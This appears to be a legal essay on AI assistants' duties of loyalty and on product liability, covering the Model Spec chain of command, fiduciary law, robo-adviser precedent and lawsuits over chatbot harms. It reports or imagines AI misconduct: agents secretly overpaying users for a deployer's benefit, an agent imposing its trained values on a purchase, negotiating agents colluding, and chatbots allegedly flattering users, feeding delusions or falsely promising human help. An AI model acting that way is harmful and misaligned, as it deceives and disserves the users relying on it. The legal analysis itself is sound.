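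Making the system obey only the user would also be a bad idea. Cheong and colleagues warn that an agent with undivided loyalty to its user might ignore its provider's safety limits, and would then help with a crime as readily as with a legal task.

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) shows how a user can lose out in this arrangement without noticing. She asks an agent to buy an item for less than $500. It finds the item at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company deploying the agent has a deal with that seller. The agent has stayed within her budget and completed the task, so it looks helpful and harmless, and she never learns that she overpaid by $25. The company can arrange this through a system prompt, instructions that it adds to the conversation and the user normally doesn't see.

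OpenAI ranks these competing claims in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. An earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, gives the order as platform (OpenAI itself), developer, user. OpenAI uses "developer" to mean a business that builds an application on its model; other writers call such a business a deployer.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the document around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. The new version keeps a chain of command in much the same order as before. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it, OpenAI sets the boundaries, businesses direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates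 Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. "Human intent" therefore covers the intent of several parties, and the user's ranks below the others where they conflict. The document is also a statement of aims, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

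An assistant that ranks the user's instructions last is not disloyal in itself. A law firm forbids its lawyers to forge documents for clients, but the clients can still count on their loyalty. Whether the assistant is disloyal depends on what the higher-ranking instructions are for. A rule against helping to build weapons protects other people, while a rule that favours a seller in return for a payment serves the company. Some rules do both. The goals of the October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) included protecting the company from legal and reputational harm, which usually benefits users too, but not always. An assistant might, for example, give a vague answer to someone with an urgent medical question because a clear one could lead to a lawsuit.

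Riedl and Desai criticise an example in the February 2025 version of the Model Spec. A customer asks a seller's assistant about a competitor's product, and the approved answer declines and offers to describe the seller's similar products. Customers expect this of a shop's own chatbot, but the same instruction would make an agent disloyal if a user had sent it to find the best price. The chain of command is identical in the two cases, so it can't settle whether the company owes loyalty. The cases differ in whom the company has led the user to believe the assistant is acting for.

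That suggests, as a starting point, that the company that offers an assistant as acting for the user should owe her loyalty, and the companies behind it should owe duties that match what they control, much as Lange proposes. Cheong and colleagues point to laws that already divide responsibility this way. The Investment Advisers Act coordinates the responsibilities of advisers, brokers and the custodians who hold clients' assets. California's Talent Agencies Act forbids agents to share fees with the employers who hire their clients.

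Proof would still be difficult. A user who paid $450 could not tell whether the trainer, the application company or a simple error was to blame, and the companies could blame each other. Cheong and colleagues suggest shifting the burden of proof to a defendant that controls the relevant evidence. The user would then need to show only that the agent passed over a cheaper offer, and the company would have to produce its system prompt and explain the agent's choice. Honest companies would have to keep better records, which seems reasonable if they offer to spend other people's money.

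### When the user wants something harmful

A person who asks for advice on vapes may know that vaping is bad for her. Erickson worries that an assistant with a duty to serve her best interests would refuse to help. Across millions of conversations, such refusals would give a few companies a great deal of influence over how adults live.

Companies can impose their values on users even when their assistants don't refuse a request. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a user asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $500. Two sellers offer the same model, and the agent picks the more expensive one because that seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, which fits the values the agent acquired in training. Nobody receives a commission. The user may share the concern, but the agent didn't ask whether she wanted to pay more to support it.

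OpenAI gives a similar reason for its chain of command. It says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a sound argument against an assistant that tries to improve people, but it doesn't justify giving a business's instructions priority over the user's.

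The best reply to the worry about paternalism is that loyalty is mainly a ban on self-dealing. Erickson draws this view from agency scholarship and stresses that a fiduciary is an adviser, not a moral authority. A loyal company could let its assistant tell an adult which vapes are available and warn her about the risks, but could not let it recommend a brand that pays the company. If she asked about small-business loans on a platform funded by payday lenders, the company would have to disclose that funding. Investment advisers already judge a client's best interest in light of the client's own objectives, so a client who wants to retire early and live modestly is entitled to advice on how to do that.

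A ban on self-dealing would not cover the phonograph sale, because the company gained nothing from it. Another part of agency law would help, because the Restatement requires an agent to interpret instructions as the principal would reasonably want. A buyer who sets a price limit presumably wants the cheaper of two identical products, and an agent that is unsure can ask the buyer.

The late-night conversation is a harder case because the user wants to continue, and cutting her off for her own good would be paternalistic. If the company charges a flat fee, has never trained the assistant on retention, and simply offers one that people enjoy talking to at two in the morning, the duty of loyalty provides little basis for intervening, even if the conversations are making her worse. Any obligation to intervene would have to come from the duty of care or from product liability.

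Erickson would go further and have a fiduciary assistant change its behaviour when a user shows signs of distress. To decide which harms justify this, he would consider how severe and likely they are, whether they are sudden or gradual, and whether they affect anyone else. These factors are sensible, but a court would weigh the same ones in a negligence case, and they don't depend on whose interests the company was serving. Treating them as part of loyalty would bring back the paternalism that the ban on self-dealing avoids.

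### Two users, one assistant

A woman is selling her car and tells her assistant that she would accept $7,000. The buyer uses the same company's assistant and has told it that he would pay up to $9,000. Every extra $100 for her costs him $100, so the company cannot get the best price for both. Kolt raises this kind of case, where one company operates both agents in a negotiation. Agency law lets a person act for both sides of a deal only if both give informed consent. The company could ask these two, but Kolt points out that getting consent from all the users whose interests might conflict would be impractical, since a popular system may have millions of users.

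Kolt concludes that AI agents should not show "single-minded loyalty" to one user and should serve a wider range of interests, including those of people affected by their actions. This is persuasive for agents that might harm outsiders, such as one that runs an online business and buys from suppliers who pollute. It is less persuasive as a response to conflicts between customers. Most fiduciaries serve more than one person, as Kolt notes, and the law still requires them to be loyal. The rules for trustees and investment advisers deal with such conflicts by forbidding favouritism. Trustees must be impartial between beneficiaries, and an adviser with too few shares for all its clients must allocate them fairly, though not necessarily equally.

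If the buyer and seller of a car both negotiate through the same company's assistant, impartiality would require the company to tell both users that it is acting for both, and to keep each one's limit secret from the other. Software may keep these secrets better than people do, because a company can run the two conversations separately with no shared memory, while a human broker who has heard both figures can't forget them. It is less clear whether impartiality would allow a user who pays for a premium subscription to have a stronger negotiator. People can pay for a better lawyer, but not normally from a firm that also represents their opponent.

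The company's own interests could still conflict with its customers'. If it earned a fee on each completed sale, it would benefit from a quick agreement at any price, and might train both sides' agents to give in early. Kolt also warns that agents may collude. A seller's agent and a buyer's agent built on the same model could settle into a pattern that suits neither customer, without anyone planning it.

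Fiduciary law helps least with conflicts between users that come from the assistant's design. An assistant that contradicts people more often may protect one user who is losing touch with reality but irritate a thousand who are not. Adjustable settings would reduce the problem, but someone still has to choose the default. A ban on self-dealing would at least stop the company from choosing a default because it earns the most. The company could still weigh its users' interests against each other, though its answer might be debatable.

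### Robo-advisers already owe it

For years, American securities law has imposed fiduciary duties on firms that advise clients through software. A robo-adviser's client fills in an online questionnaire about her age, income, goals and attitude to risk. An algorithm then chooses and manages her portfolio, often without her speaking to a person. Nobody had to decide whether an algorithm could be loyal, because the firm registers with the SEC as an investment adviser and owes the duties itself.

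In February 2017 the SEC's staff published guidance on how robo-advisers could meet their obligations under the Investment Advisers Act. A firm should explain that an algorithm manages the account, what the algorithm assumes, and when a person might override it. It should also disclose any outsider's role in developing the algorithm if that creates a conflict of interest. The staff gave the example of a third party that supplies an algorithm at a discount and earns fees from products the algorithm directs clients into. The firm's client questionnaire has to gather enough information to support suitable advice, and the firm should have a way to handle inconsistent answers, such as a message that prompts the client to reconsider. The firm also needs a compliance programme that includes testing and monitoring the algorithm.

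The SEC's 2022 case against Charles Schwab is close to the loan example. Schwab advertised its robo-adviser as having no advisory fee, but the software kept between 6 and just over 29 per cent of each client's portfolio in cash. Schwab moved the cash to its affiliated bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. In its disclosures from March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab attributed the cash to a disciplined method of building portfolios. The SEC found that Schwab's own analyses showed the cash would reduce clients' returns under most market conditions, at the same level of risk.

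Three Schwab companies settled for $187 million without admitting or denying the findings. They paid about $52 million in disgorgement and interest and a $135 million penalty. The SEC identified a conflict of interest and estimated its size in dollars, even though the advice came from software that applied the same policy to a very large number of people.

The precedent has limits even for robo-advisers. The SEC charged Schwab with misleading its clients, not with holding too much cash. Schwab could probably have kept the arrangement if it had explained plainly what the cash would cost clients and how Schwab profited from it. A duty that a company can satisfy through disclosure is much weaker than the one Lange has in mind.

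A general assistant raises further problems because its function is not fixed. The SEC could compare Schwab's robo-adviser portfolios with ones that held less cash. An auditor could make a similar comparison for loans and hotels, where price and quality give some measure of good advice, but there is no such benchmark for comforting someone whose father has died. A robo-adviser also asks every client the questions its designers thought necessary, whereas an assistant learns facts as they come up, so it may know about a user's divorce and insomnia but not her income.

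It is also less clear whether the law applies to a general-purpose assistant. The Investment Advisers Act covers firms in the business of advising on securities for compensation, which is all a robo-adviser does. A company whose assistant discusses pension funds but also helps with recipes and spreadsheets could argue that it is not in that business. Loans and hotel bookings are not securities, so the Act would not cover advice about them.

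The 2017 guidance also warned firms against suggesting that their service covers more than it does. For example, a firm whose robo-adviser doesn't consider a client's debts and taxes should not imply that it offers a complete financial plan. General assistants are attractive largely because they will discuss almost anything, so users have little sense of where competent, disinterested advice stops. Better-timed disclosures might help. A robo-adviser's client may read a disclosure once, at sign-up, and forget it. An assistant can detect when a conversation turns from a user's worries to borrowing, and the company could have it tell the user then which lenders pay for referrals and what information about the user's finances it lacks.

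## Do courts treat an AI assistant as a product?

Someone injured by an AI assistant may not need a fiduciary relationship to sue. She can bring a product liability claim instead, but only if the assistant counts as a product. American courts apply strict liability to products and usually judge services by negligence, so a patient or a lawyer's client generally has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care.

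The legal divide between products and services goes back to mass production. In SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, Morgan Mitruka of the California Constitution Center traces strict liability to Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court, who argued in 1944 that manufacturers could anticipate hazards and insure against them far better than the public could. People who bought factory goods could not judge whether they were sound and had often never dealt with the manufacturer. A client who hires someone directly has a contract and can more easily prove carelessness, so courts kept services under negligence law.

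Design and warning claims are only partly strict, so strict product liability differs less from negligence than its name suggests, but the difference still matters. Where a court uses the consumer-expectations test, a plaintiff can win even if the company was careful. Plaintiffs can also sue businesses that distributed the assistant without designing it, and some states, including Florida, let injured bystanders sue. In a negligence case, the company can argue that it owed the plaintiff no duty.

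Some scholars think strict liability would be a mistake for AI systems. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, who argues that strict liability rests on the assumption that courts can weigh all of a system's consequences, including benefits that nobody notices. He fears it would discourage companies from offering systems that do far more good than harm. His objection is strongest against the consumer-expectations test, because the risk-utility test already lets a company argue that a safer design would have deprived users of benefits.

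### How judges classify software

Section 402A of the second Restatement doesn't define "product", but its examples include a car, a water heater and a chair. The third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property sold for use or consumption. It also includes other things, such as electricity, when people distribute and use them in a sufficiently similar way. Judges have had to decide whether software is similar enough.

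Lanphear, a Reed Smith lawyer who writes for companies' defence lawyers, finds three approaches in recent decisions. One compares each feature with something physical. A federal court in California used it in 2023 in suits that hundreds of plaintiffs had brought against social media companies. In its *Order granting and denying in part*, the court examined each function that the plaintiffs called defective, rather than deciding "all or nothing" whether the platforms were products. Parental controls, which do a similar job to a childproof cap on a medicine bottle, counted as a product. An assistant's age check would probably count too, but the assistant's tone of voice has no obvious physical counterpart.

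Another approach looks at the app as a whole. The leading example is *T.V. v. Grindr, LLC*, a 2024 case in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. A parent sued the dating app Grindr over the death of a child who had allegedly met adults for sex through the app while still a minor and later died by suicide. The magistrate judge reasoned that Grindr had designed the app, marketed it, distributed it worldwide and profited from it. The parent also blamed Grindr's own choices, such as not using age-detection tools and showing the nearest users first, rather than the messages users sent.

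Lanphear objects that books, newspapers and many services would meet this test too. The decision is also weaker authority than she suggests by calling it a holding, because it was a recommendation to the district judge. Grindr objected to it, and the parties agreed to end the case before the judge adopted it.

The remaining approach separates design from content. Courts have long refused to treat ideas and words as products, even when someone blames them for a killing. One woman sued a video game company because its game had allegedly inspired a player to stab her son, and she lost because the game's ideas and words were not a product. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), by contrast, a Florida court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product. The plaintiff, who had been hit by a Lyft driver, argued that the app's design had distracted the driver, not that any information in the app was at fault.

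These approaches have produced inconsistent results, sometimes for the same app.

| Ruling | Software | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Doe v. Uber* (2020) and *Flores v. Uber* (2022), California state courts | Uber | Mainly a transport service |
| *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), Florida state court | Lyft | Product, for a claim about design |
| *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), California state court | Facebook | More like a service |
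| *Ziencik v. Snap* (2023), federal court, California law | Snapchat | Not a product |
| Social media cases (2023), California state court | Instagram, YouTube and others | Not products |
| Social media cases (2023), federal court in California | Instagram, YouTube and others | Some features can support product claims |
| *Neville v. Snap* (2024), California state court | Snapchat | Undecided, but product claims could proceed |
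| *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024), federal court in Florida | Grindr | Product, in a recommendation the district judge never adopted |
| *In re Uber* (2024), federal court, California law | Uber | Product |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), federal court, Florida law | Character.AI | Product, for claims about design |

The judge in *Neville* called the choice between a product and a service a "false dichotomy" for an app like Snapchat. Only *Garcia* concerned an AI chatbot. The line between design and content is much harder to draw for chatbots because the company's own model produces the words, whereas on Snapchat or Grindr the company designs the software and other people write the messages.

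### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app in which people talk to chatbots that play characters. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded its maker, Character Technologies, after leaving Google, which had refused to release their earlier chatbot to the public. *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out Garcia's allegations, which the judge had to treat as true at that stage.

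Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was fourteen when he downloaded the app in April 2023. It was then rated for ages twelve and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, sometimes sexually, and within a couple of months he was addicted. He paid $9.99 a month for the premium version, quit his school's junior basketball team and spent more time alone. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged messages with a character he felt he was in love with, and died by suicide moments later.

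Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google for product liability, negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The defendants replied that Character.AI was a service.

Judge Anne Conway ruled in May 2025 that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained about both the app's content (the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide) and its design (the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the user's inability to block indecent material, and the characters' human mannerisms). Conway allowed the product claims to continue because, in her view, the alleged design defects were what made the harmful conversations possible.

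This reasoning favors plaintiffs, since almost any harmful reply can be traced to some design choice. Garcia described characters that displayed moving dots, as if someone were typing, and that wrote "Uhm" or stuttered to seem nervous. The dots belong to the interface and "Uhm" is part of what the model writes, but Conway listed human mannerisms among the design choices without separating the two. If other judges follow her, a plaintiff could argue that an assistant's flattery is also design, because it comes from how the company trained the model and nobody at the company wrote the flattering sentence.

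Conway's negligence ruling also matters for the fiduciary model, because it did not depend on Sewell's trust in the characters. Garcia argued that the company had a special relationship with her son because it controlled an app aimed at minors, but she cited no authority for this. Conway instead found an ordinary duty of care, because the company had released something that created a foreseeable risk and could control that risk.

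The unjust enrichment claim also survived. Garcia wanted the defendants to give up what they had gained from her son's subscription fees and personal data. This remedy resembles disgorgement, but the claim does not require the defendants to be fiduciaries. Conway dismissed only the claim for emotional distress, and declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

The judge did not decide whether the design was defective or caused Sewell's death, because nobody had yet tested the evidence. She applied Florida law, and judges elsewhere need not follow her. Design choices are also easier to find in a companion app that imitates people than in a general assistant that gives one wrong answer about a medicine.

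No appeals court will review the decision. According to ABC 17 News, a court filing of January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available.

### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI has faced a growing number of similar suits since August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued over his conversations with ChatGPT. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal, explains that the plaintiffs rely on strict liability and argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

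The parents of Zane Shamblin make a similar claim about GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT when he used it. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), they allege that ChatGPT kept talking to their son for four hours before his death. They also allege that it displayed a message about handing him over to a human, but the conversation continued with ChatGPT. The allegation about the message could be important under Conway's approach, because a false promise of human help looks more like a faulty safety feature than an idea the chatbot expressed.

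In February 2026, according to the National Law Review, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI so that one judge could manage them together. The proceeding is titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but the coordination order did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

Plaintiffs' lawyers have prepared for the possibility that courts won't treat an AI assistant as a product. *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint by Edelson PC, pleads strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, but also negligence, negligent failure to warn and negligent entrustment. If the judge decides that ChatGPT is a service, Doe loses the strict liability claims and can continue with the others.

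Newer private suits cover a wider range of harms. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that litigates for people harmed by technology, helped file several in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. In two others, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. The day before those suits, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over the collection of children's data. A November suit, reported in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan to kill him.

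State governments have mostly taken a different route. On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida's 83-page complaint calls ChatGPT a dangerous product and seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued on October 14. These eight states share lawyers, and their complaints share large identical passages, but each state filed separately in its own courts, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Iowa added a count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Texas sued later in October under its consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

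Whether ChatGPT is a product matters less in these state cases, because a state can usually accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety either way. A state can also allege financial harm, which the economic loss rule would normally keep out of a product liability claim. The October suits, for example, mention poor tax advice.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product. The rulings so far have concerned other matters. In April, for example, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss a suit on behalf of the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI had objected to a parallel suit in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Seeborg let both suits continue, but his decision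 has no bearing on strict liability.

The widow of a victim of the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's response that it had no way of knowing his plans and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. OpenAI has also raised a free-speech defence, which the widow disputes, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

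Whether ChatGPT counts as a product could matter a lot to someone in her position. She never used it, so it is hard for her to show that OpenAI owed her a duty. Florida's highest court has extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders, so treating ChatGPT as a product would weaken any argument that OpenAI owed her no duty. She would still have to prove that a defect in ChatGPT caused the shooting.

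Lanphear thinks disputing causation may be the best defence for companies that offer AI health tools, because they can point to a user's existing illness, other sources of information and what the user typed. Companies can make the same argument in the suicide cases. Habib's lawyers seem to have anticipated it, since they stress that he had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death.

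### What the Los Angeles jury decided

The most prominent verdict on harmful software design concerned social media. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable to K.G.M., a twenty-year-old woman who said that using their platforms as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial (Fortune, 2026).

The claims in this case were for negligence, although many commentators treat the result as a product liability verdict. The law firm Epstein Becker Green, for instance, wrote that a jury had "applied product liability logic to algorithmic design". Judge Carolyn Kuhl had dismissed the product liability claims in October 2023, holding that social media platforms are not products, but she let the plaintiffs continue in negligence. She wrote that fitting the case into product law would be like putting "a four-dimensional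 peg into a three-dimensional hole". In November 2025, she refused to end K.G.M.'s case before trial (*Christina Arlington Smith vs TikTok Inc*, 2025).

In the Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), the jurors found that Meta was negligent in "the design or operation of Instagram" and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They also found that Meta knew, or should have known, that Instagram was dangerous to minors and that users would not realise it. They found that Meta failed to warn users adequately, and that a reasonable platform operator would have done so. The form never uses the words "product" or "defect". The court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) contains similar questions about YouTube.

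The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent and YouTube for 30 per cent. It also found that both companies had acted with malice, and added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. In total, Meta owes $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million. The legal newspaper Daily Journal reports that the jurors split ten to two on negligence. In June the court refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

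Epstein Becker Green has a point about the substance, because the jurors considered design and warnings, much as they would in a product case. But the verdict doesn't set a precedent for calling an app a product, and an AI company could cite Kuhl's 2023 ruling against the idea. It may be more useful for injured users to know that they can win without product status. K.G.M. had to prove carelessness and persuaded ten of the twelve jurors.

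### Is a personal adviser a service?

AI companies have a better argument than Meta had that what they offer is not a product. Kuhl reasoned that both tests for defective design assume a static thing with a well-understood function. Everyone knows what a lawnmower is supposed to do, but people want such different things from social media, from pictures of their grandchildren to new customers, that she saw no ordinary expectation to measure a platform against. People use a general assistant for even more varied purposes, and it adapts each reply to the person asking.

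AI companies have argued in pending cases that generative AI is a service. Lanphear describes how a company could make this argument about an assistant that reads a user's medical records and suggests whether she needs urgent care. The company would compare the assistant to a triage service or a healthcare provider. A bad answer would then be a failure of judgement, which strict liability would not fit well.

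Mitruka replies that the argument from personalisation confuses the product with its output. A hammer is a product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture, and a social media app has the same architecture for everyone, even though each user sees different posts. Mitruka also argues that a service depends on individual human judgement, so an AI medical app, which replaces that judgement with a mass-distributed system, is a product.

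The hammer is a poor comparison for an assistant, because a toolmaker doesn't build the house, whereas the AI company's model writes the advice. The point about human judgement is more convincing. A doctor considers one patient at a time, but a company can train a model once and offer it to millions of people, so a tendency to miss emergencies will recur among all of them. Traynor had a similar problem in mind. A court could reasonably treat age checks, crisis messages and trained behaviours as parts of a product, and judge a single piece of advice as a service. Epstein Becker Green also expect courts to decide feature by feature, and suggest that companies think of AI as both a product and a service.

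Winning the service argument would also create new risks for the company, because if its assistant is like a doctor or a lawyer, a court might expect it to meet their standards. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, proposes holding a company liable whenever its chatbot gives advice for which a human adviser would be liable, including for malpractice and practising without a licence.

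Nippon Life, an insurer, sued OpenAI in Illinois in March 2026 after someone used ChatGPT to conduct a lawsuit without a lawyer. The insurer alleges, among other things, that OpenAI practised law without a licence. Companies usually try to avoid such claims by stating that their assistants do not give professional advice, but this makes it awkward to argue in court that an assistant resembles a health adviser. That argument could even help a user who claims that the company is her fiduciary, although giving advice would not be enough by itself to make it one.

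Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a lawsuit in which a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. If ChatGPT is a service, he can't rely on what ordinary users expect from a product and has to prove that OpenAI was careless. But if the court applied a professional standard, he could argue that a competent doctor wouldn't have given the same advice, which may be easier than proving that there was a better way to build a language model.

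If the assistant were classed as a service, the woman who wanted a loan would lose the strict claim over the conversation that left her feeling worse, but she could still sue in negligence if she suffered an injury, as K.G.M. did. She would lose nothing over the expensive loan, because the economic loss rule already blocks a product claim. Ordinary negligence would not help her much there either, since courts usually limit it to physical harm too. But clients can recover purely financial losses from careless lawyers and accountants, so if a judge held the company to the standard of a professional financial adviser, she would be better off with the assistant classed as a service.

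## How is a defect proved in a system that talks?

Even if a court treats an AI assistant as a product, a claimant has to prove that it had a defect and that the defect injured her. Suppose the woman worried about her debts talked to her assistant until three in the morning, grew more hopeless as the conversation went on, and then harmed herself. She survives and sues the company. Some of the replies in her transcript look terrible, but they don't by themselves prove a defective design.

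### Which part of the design was at fault?

Her lawyers would have to identify a design choice and, in most states, propose a safer one. They could first argue that, if the company trained the assistant to give replies that users rate highly, it should have put less weight on approval and more on accuracy. The assistant might then have challenged her belief that she could never repay what she owed. They could also object to the memory feature that let it return every night to fears she had mentioned weeks before, or to a persona that told her it had missed her. Other safer designs could include a break in long conversations or a crisis response that connected her to a helpline.

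Each of these changes takes something away from other users. An assistant with no memory of her fears could not keep returning to them, but it also could not detect that she had been getting worse for a month. A plainer persona might be a considerable loss to a lonely widower, though not to someone fixing a spreadsheet. Crisis handling is probably the easiest change to argue for, because legislators have already required it of some products. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) notes that New York, like California, requires developers of companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services, and that New York also expects reasonable efforts to detect those users. A company that already runs such a system in two states would struggle to argue that it is impractical in the others.

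*Operational Agency* (2026) connects this weighing to Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence. A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. For an AI company, B includes the cost of content filters and human oversight. The risk-utility test for design defects involves a similar comparison, but focuses on a specific alternative design.

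The formula is harder to apply to a language model, which can answer the same message differently each time because the software usually chooses each word partly at random. The transcript therefore proves what happened to this user, but not how the assistant tends to behave. An expert could replay her side of the conversation a thousand times. If the assistant deepened her despair in 400 of the replays, the fault very likely lies in the design. If it did so in three, the company would call her case a freak accident, although that rate would still produce 3,000 bad conversations in every million like hers. Replays are imperfect evidence, because her later messages responded to particular replies that a new run may never produce.

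A company might argue that it couldn't have foreseen any particular reply. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues against this defence in the case of invented legal citations, which it traces to the model's architecture and the mix of text the user supplies. If these cause fabrication in a calculable way, it is a foreseeable engineering risk. The argument is harder to apply to a conversation about despair, where it is less clear which replies are errors. But the claimant only has to show that the company could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact words.

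*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) suggests another option, which is to apply to AI the truly strict liability that courts use for manufacturing defects. A court could then treat one disastrous reply like one contaminated bottle, and the claimant would not have to propose a better model. The analogy is imperfect because quality control can remove a bad bottle before sale, while every user of an assistant gets the same model. Courts would also need a standard for deciding which replies count as defective.

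Frequent updates cause a different problem. The company may have replaced the model several times by the time of trial, so her lawyers would need to have the old version preserved quickly. American courts generally judge a design as it was when the company sold or distributed the product. For an assistant that runs on the company's own computers, that could mean the day she signed up, the day of the last update, or the night of the conversation. If the company has since fixed the problem, federal courts won't let her use the fix to prove that the earlier design was defective, but she may use it to show that a safer design was feasible if the company denies this. An older version may help her more, because she could offer last year's model as her alternative design if it flattered users less and people found it just as useful.

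### A worked example: a break in long conversations

Suppose a plaintiff claims that the company should have made the assistant pause for the night after ninety minutes of continuous conversation. The figures here are invented. The assistant has ten million users, and long conversations contribute to 50 serious injuries a year, such as suicide attempts and psychiatric emergencies. The court values preventing each injury at $5 million. Each interruption costs a user $2 in lost time and annoyance.

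A break would also hurt a few people, since someone the conversation was helping through a bad night might be worse off when it stopped. The example includes those injuries as harm caused by the break. The second column shows a design that imposes the break only when the system detects signs of distress.

| Invented figures, per year | Break for everyone | Break only on signs of distress |
|---|---|---|
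| Serious injuries prevented | 20 | 14 |
| Value of preventing them | $100 million | $70 million |
| Conversations interrupted | 30 million | 1.5 million |
| Cost of interruptions to users | $60 million | $3 million |
| Cost of injuries the break causes | $20 million (4 injuries) | $15 million (3 injuries) |
| Engineering | $5 million | $12 million |
| Total cost | $85 million | $30 million |
| Net benefit | $15 million | $40 million |

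On these figures, both alternatives are better than no break, but the case for a universal break is easier to defeat. If it prevented 15 injuries instead of 20, its benefit would fall to $75 million, less than its cost, and the company would win. If the selective break were also a quarter less effective, its benefit would be $52.5 million against a cost of $30 million, so the claimant would still win. Her lawyers would do better to propose the selective design, even though it prevents fewer injuries. They would have to answer the objection that detecting distress means monitoring what people confide, a drawback that the table leaves out.

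The table also leaves out the earnings the company would lose if people talked to the assistant less. Under the official commentary to the third Restatement, a fall in corporate earnings does not count in the risk-utility comparison. A company that earns more from longer conversations can therefore defend them only by showing that its users benefit, which helps the claimant considerably.

In a real case, the number of injuries prevented would be the hardest figure to establish. The company could estimate it by giving the break to some users and not others, but serious injuries are so rare that even a large experiment might be inconclusive. The plaintiff's experts would probably have to rely on indirect measures, such as how often conversations become dangerous after the first hour.

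### What would a warning have to say?

A warning has to describe the danger that caused the harm. Many assistants display a line such as "AI can make mistakes", which is a reasonable warning about a misquoted interest rate but doesn't describe the risk that a long conversation could make a user more hopeless while the assistant keeps agreeing with her. The line therefore seems inadequate for claims about dependence, delusion or suicide.

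*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) considers claims that a company failed to warn that a companion was addictive or could increase the risk of suicide. It finds no precedent for such a claim involving an AI companion, but reports that courts have found similar claims against other companies potentially viable at a preliminary stage, at least where the company knew about the harm and did nothing.

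A better warning might say that the assistant tends to agree with its user, and that people in distress have sometimes got worse during long conversations. Like a conflict-of-interest disclosure, it would probably work better mid-conversation than at sign-up. Some states presume that a user would have followed an adequate warning, so she doesn't have to prove it. This presumption is less convincing for an AI assistant than for a power tool, because a person who is in despair or delusional may be unable to act on a warning.

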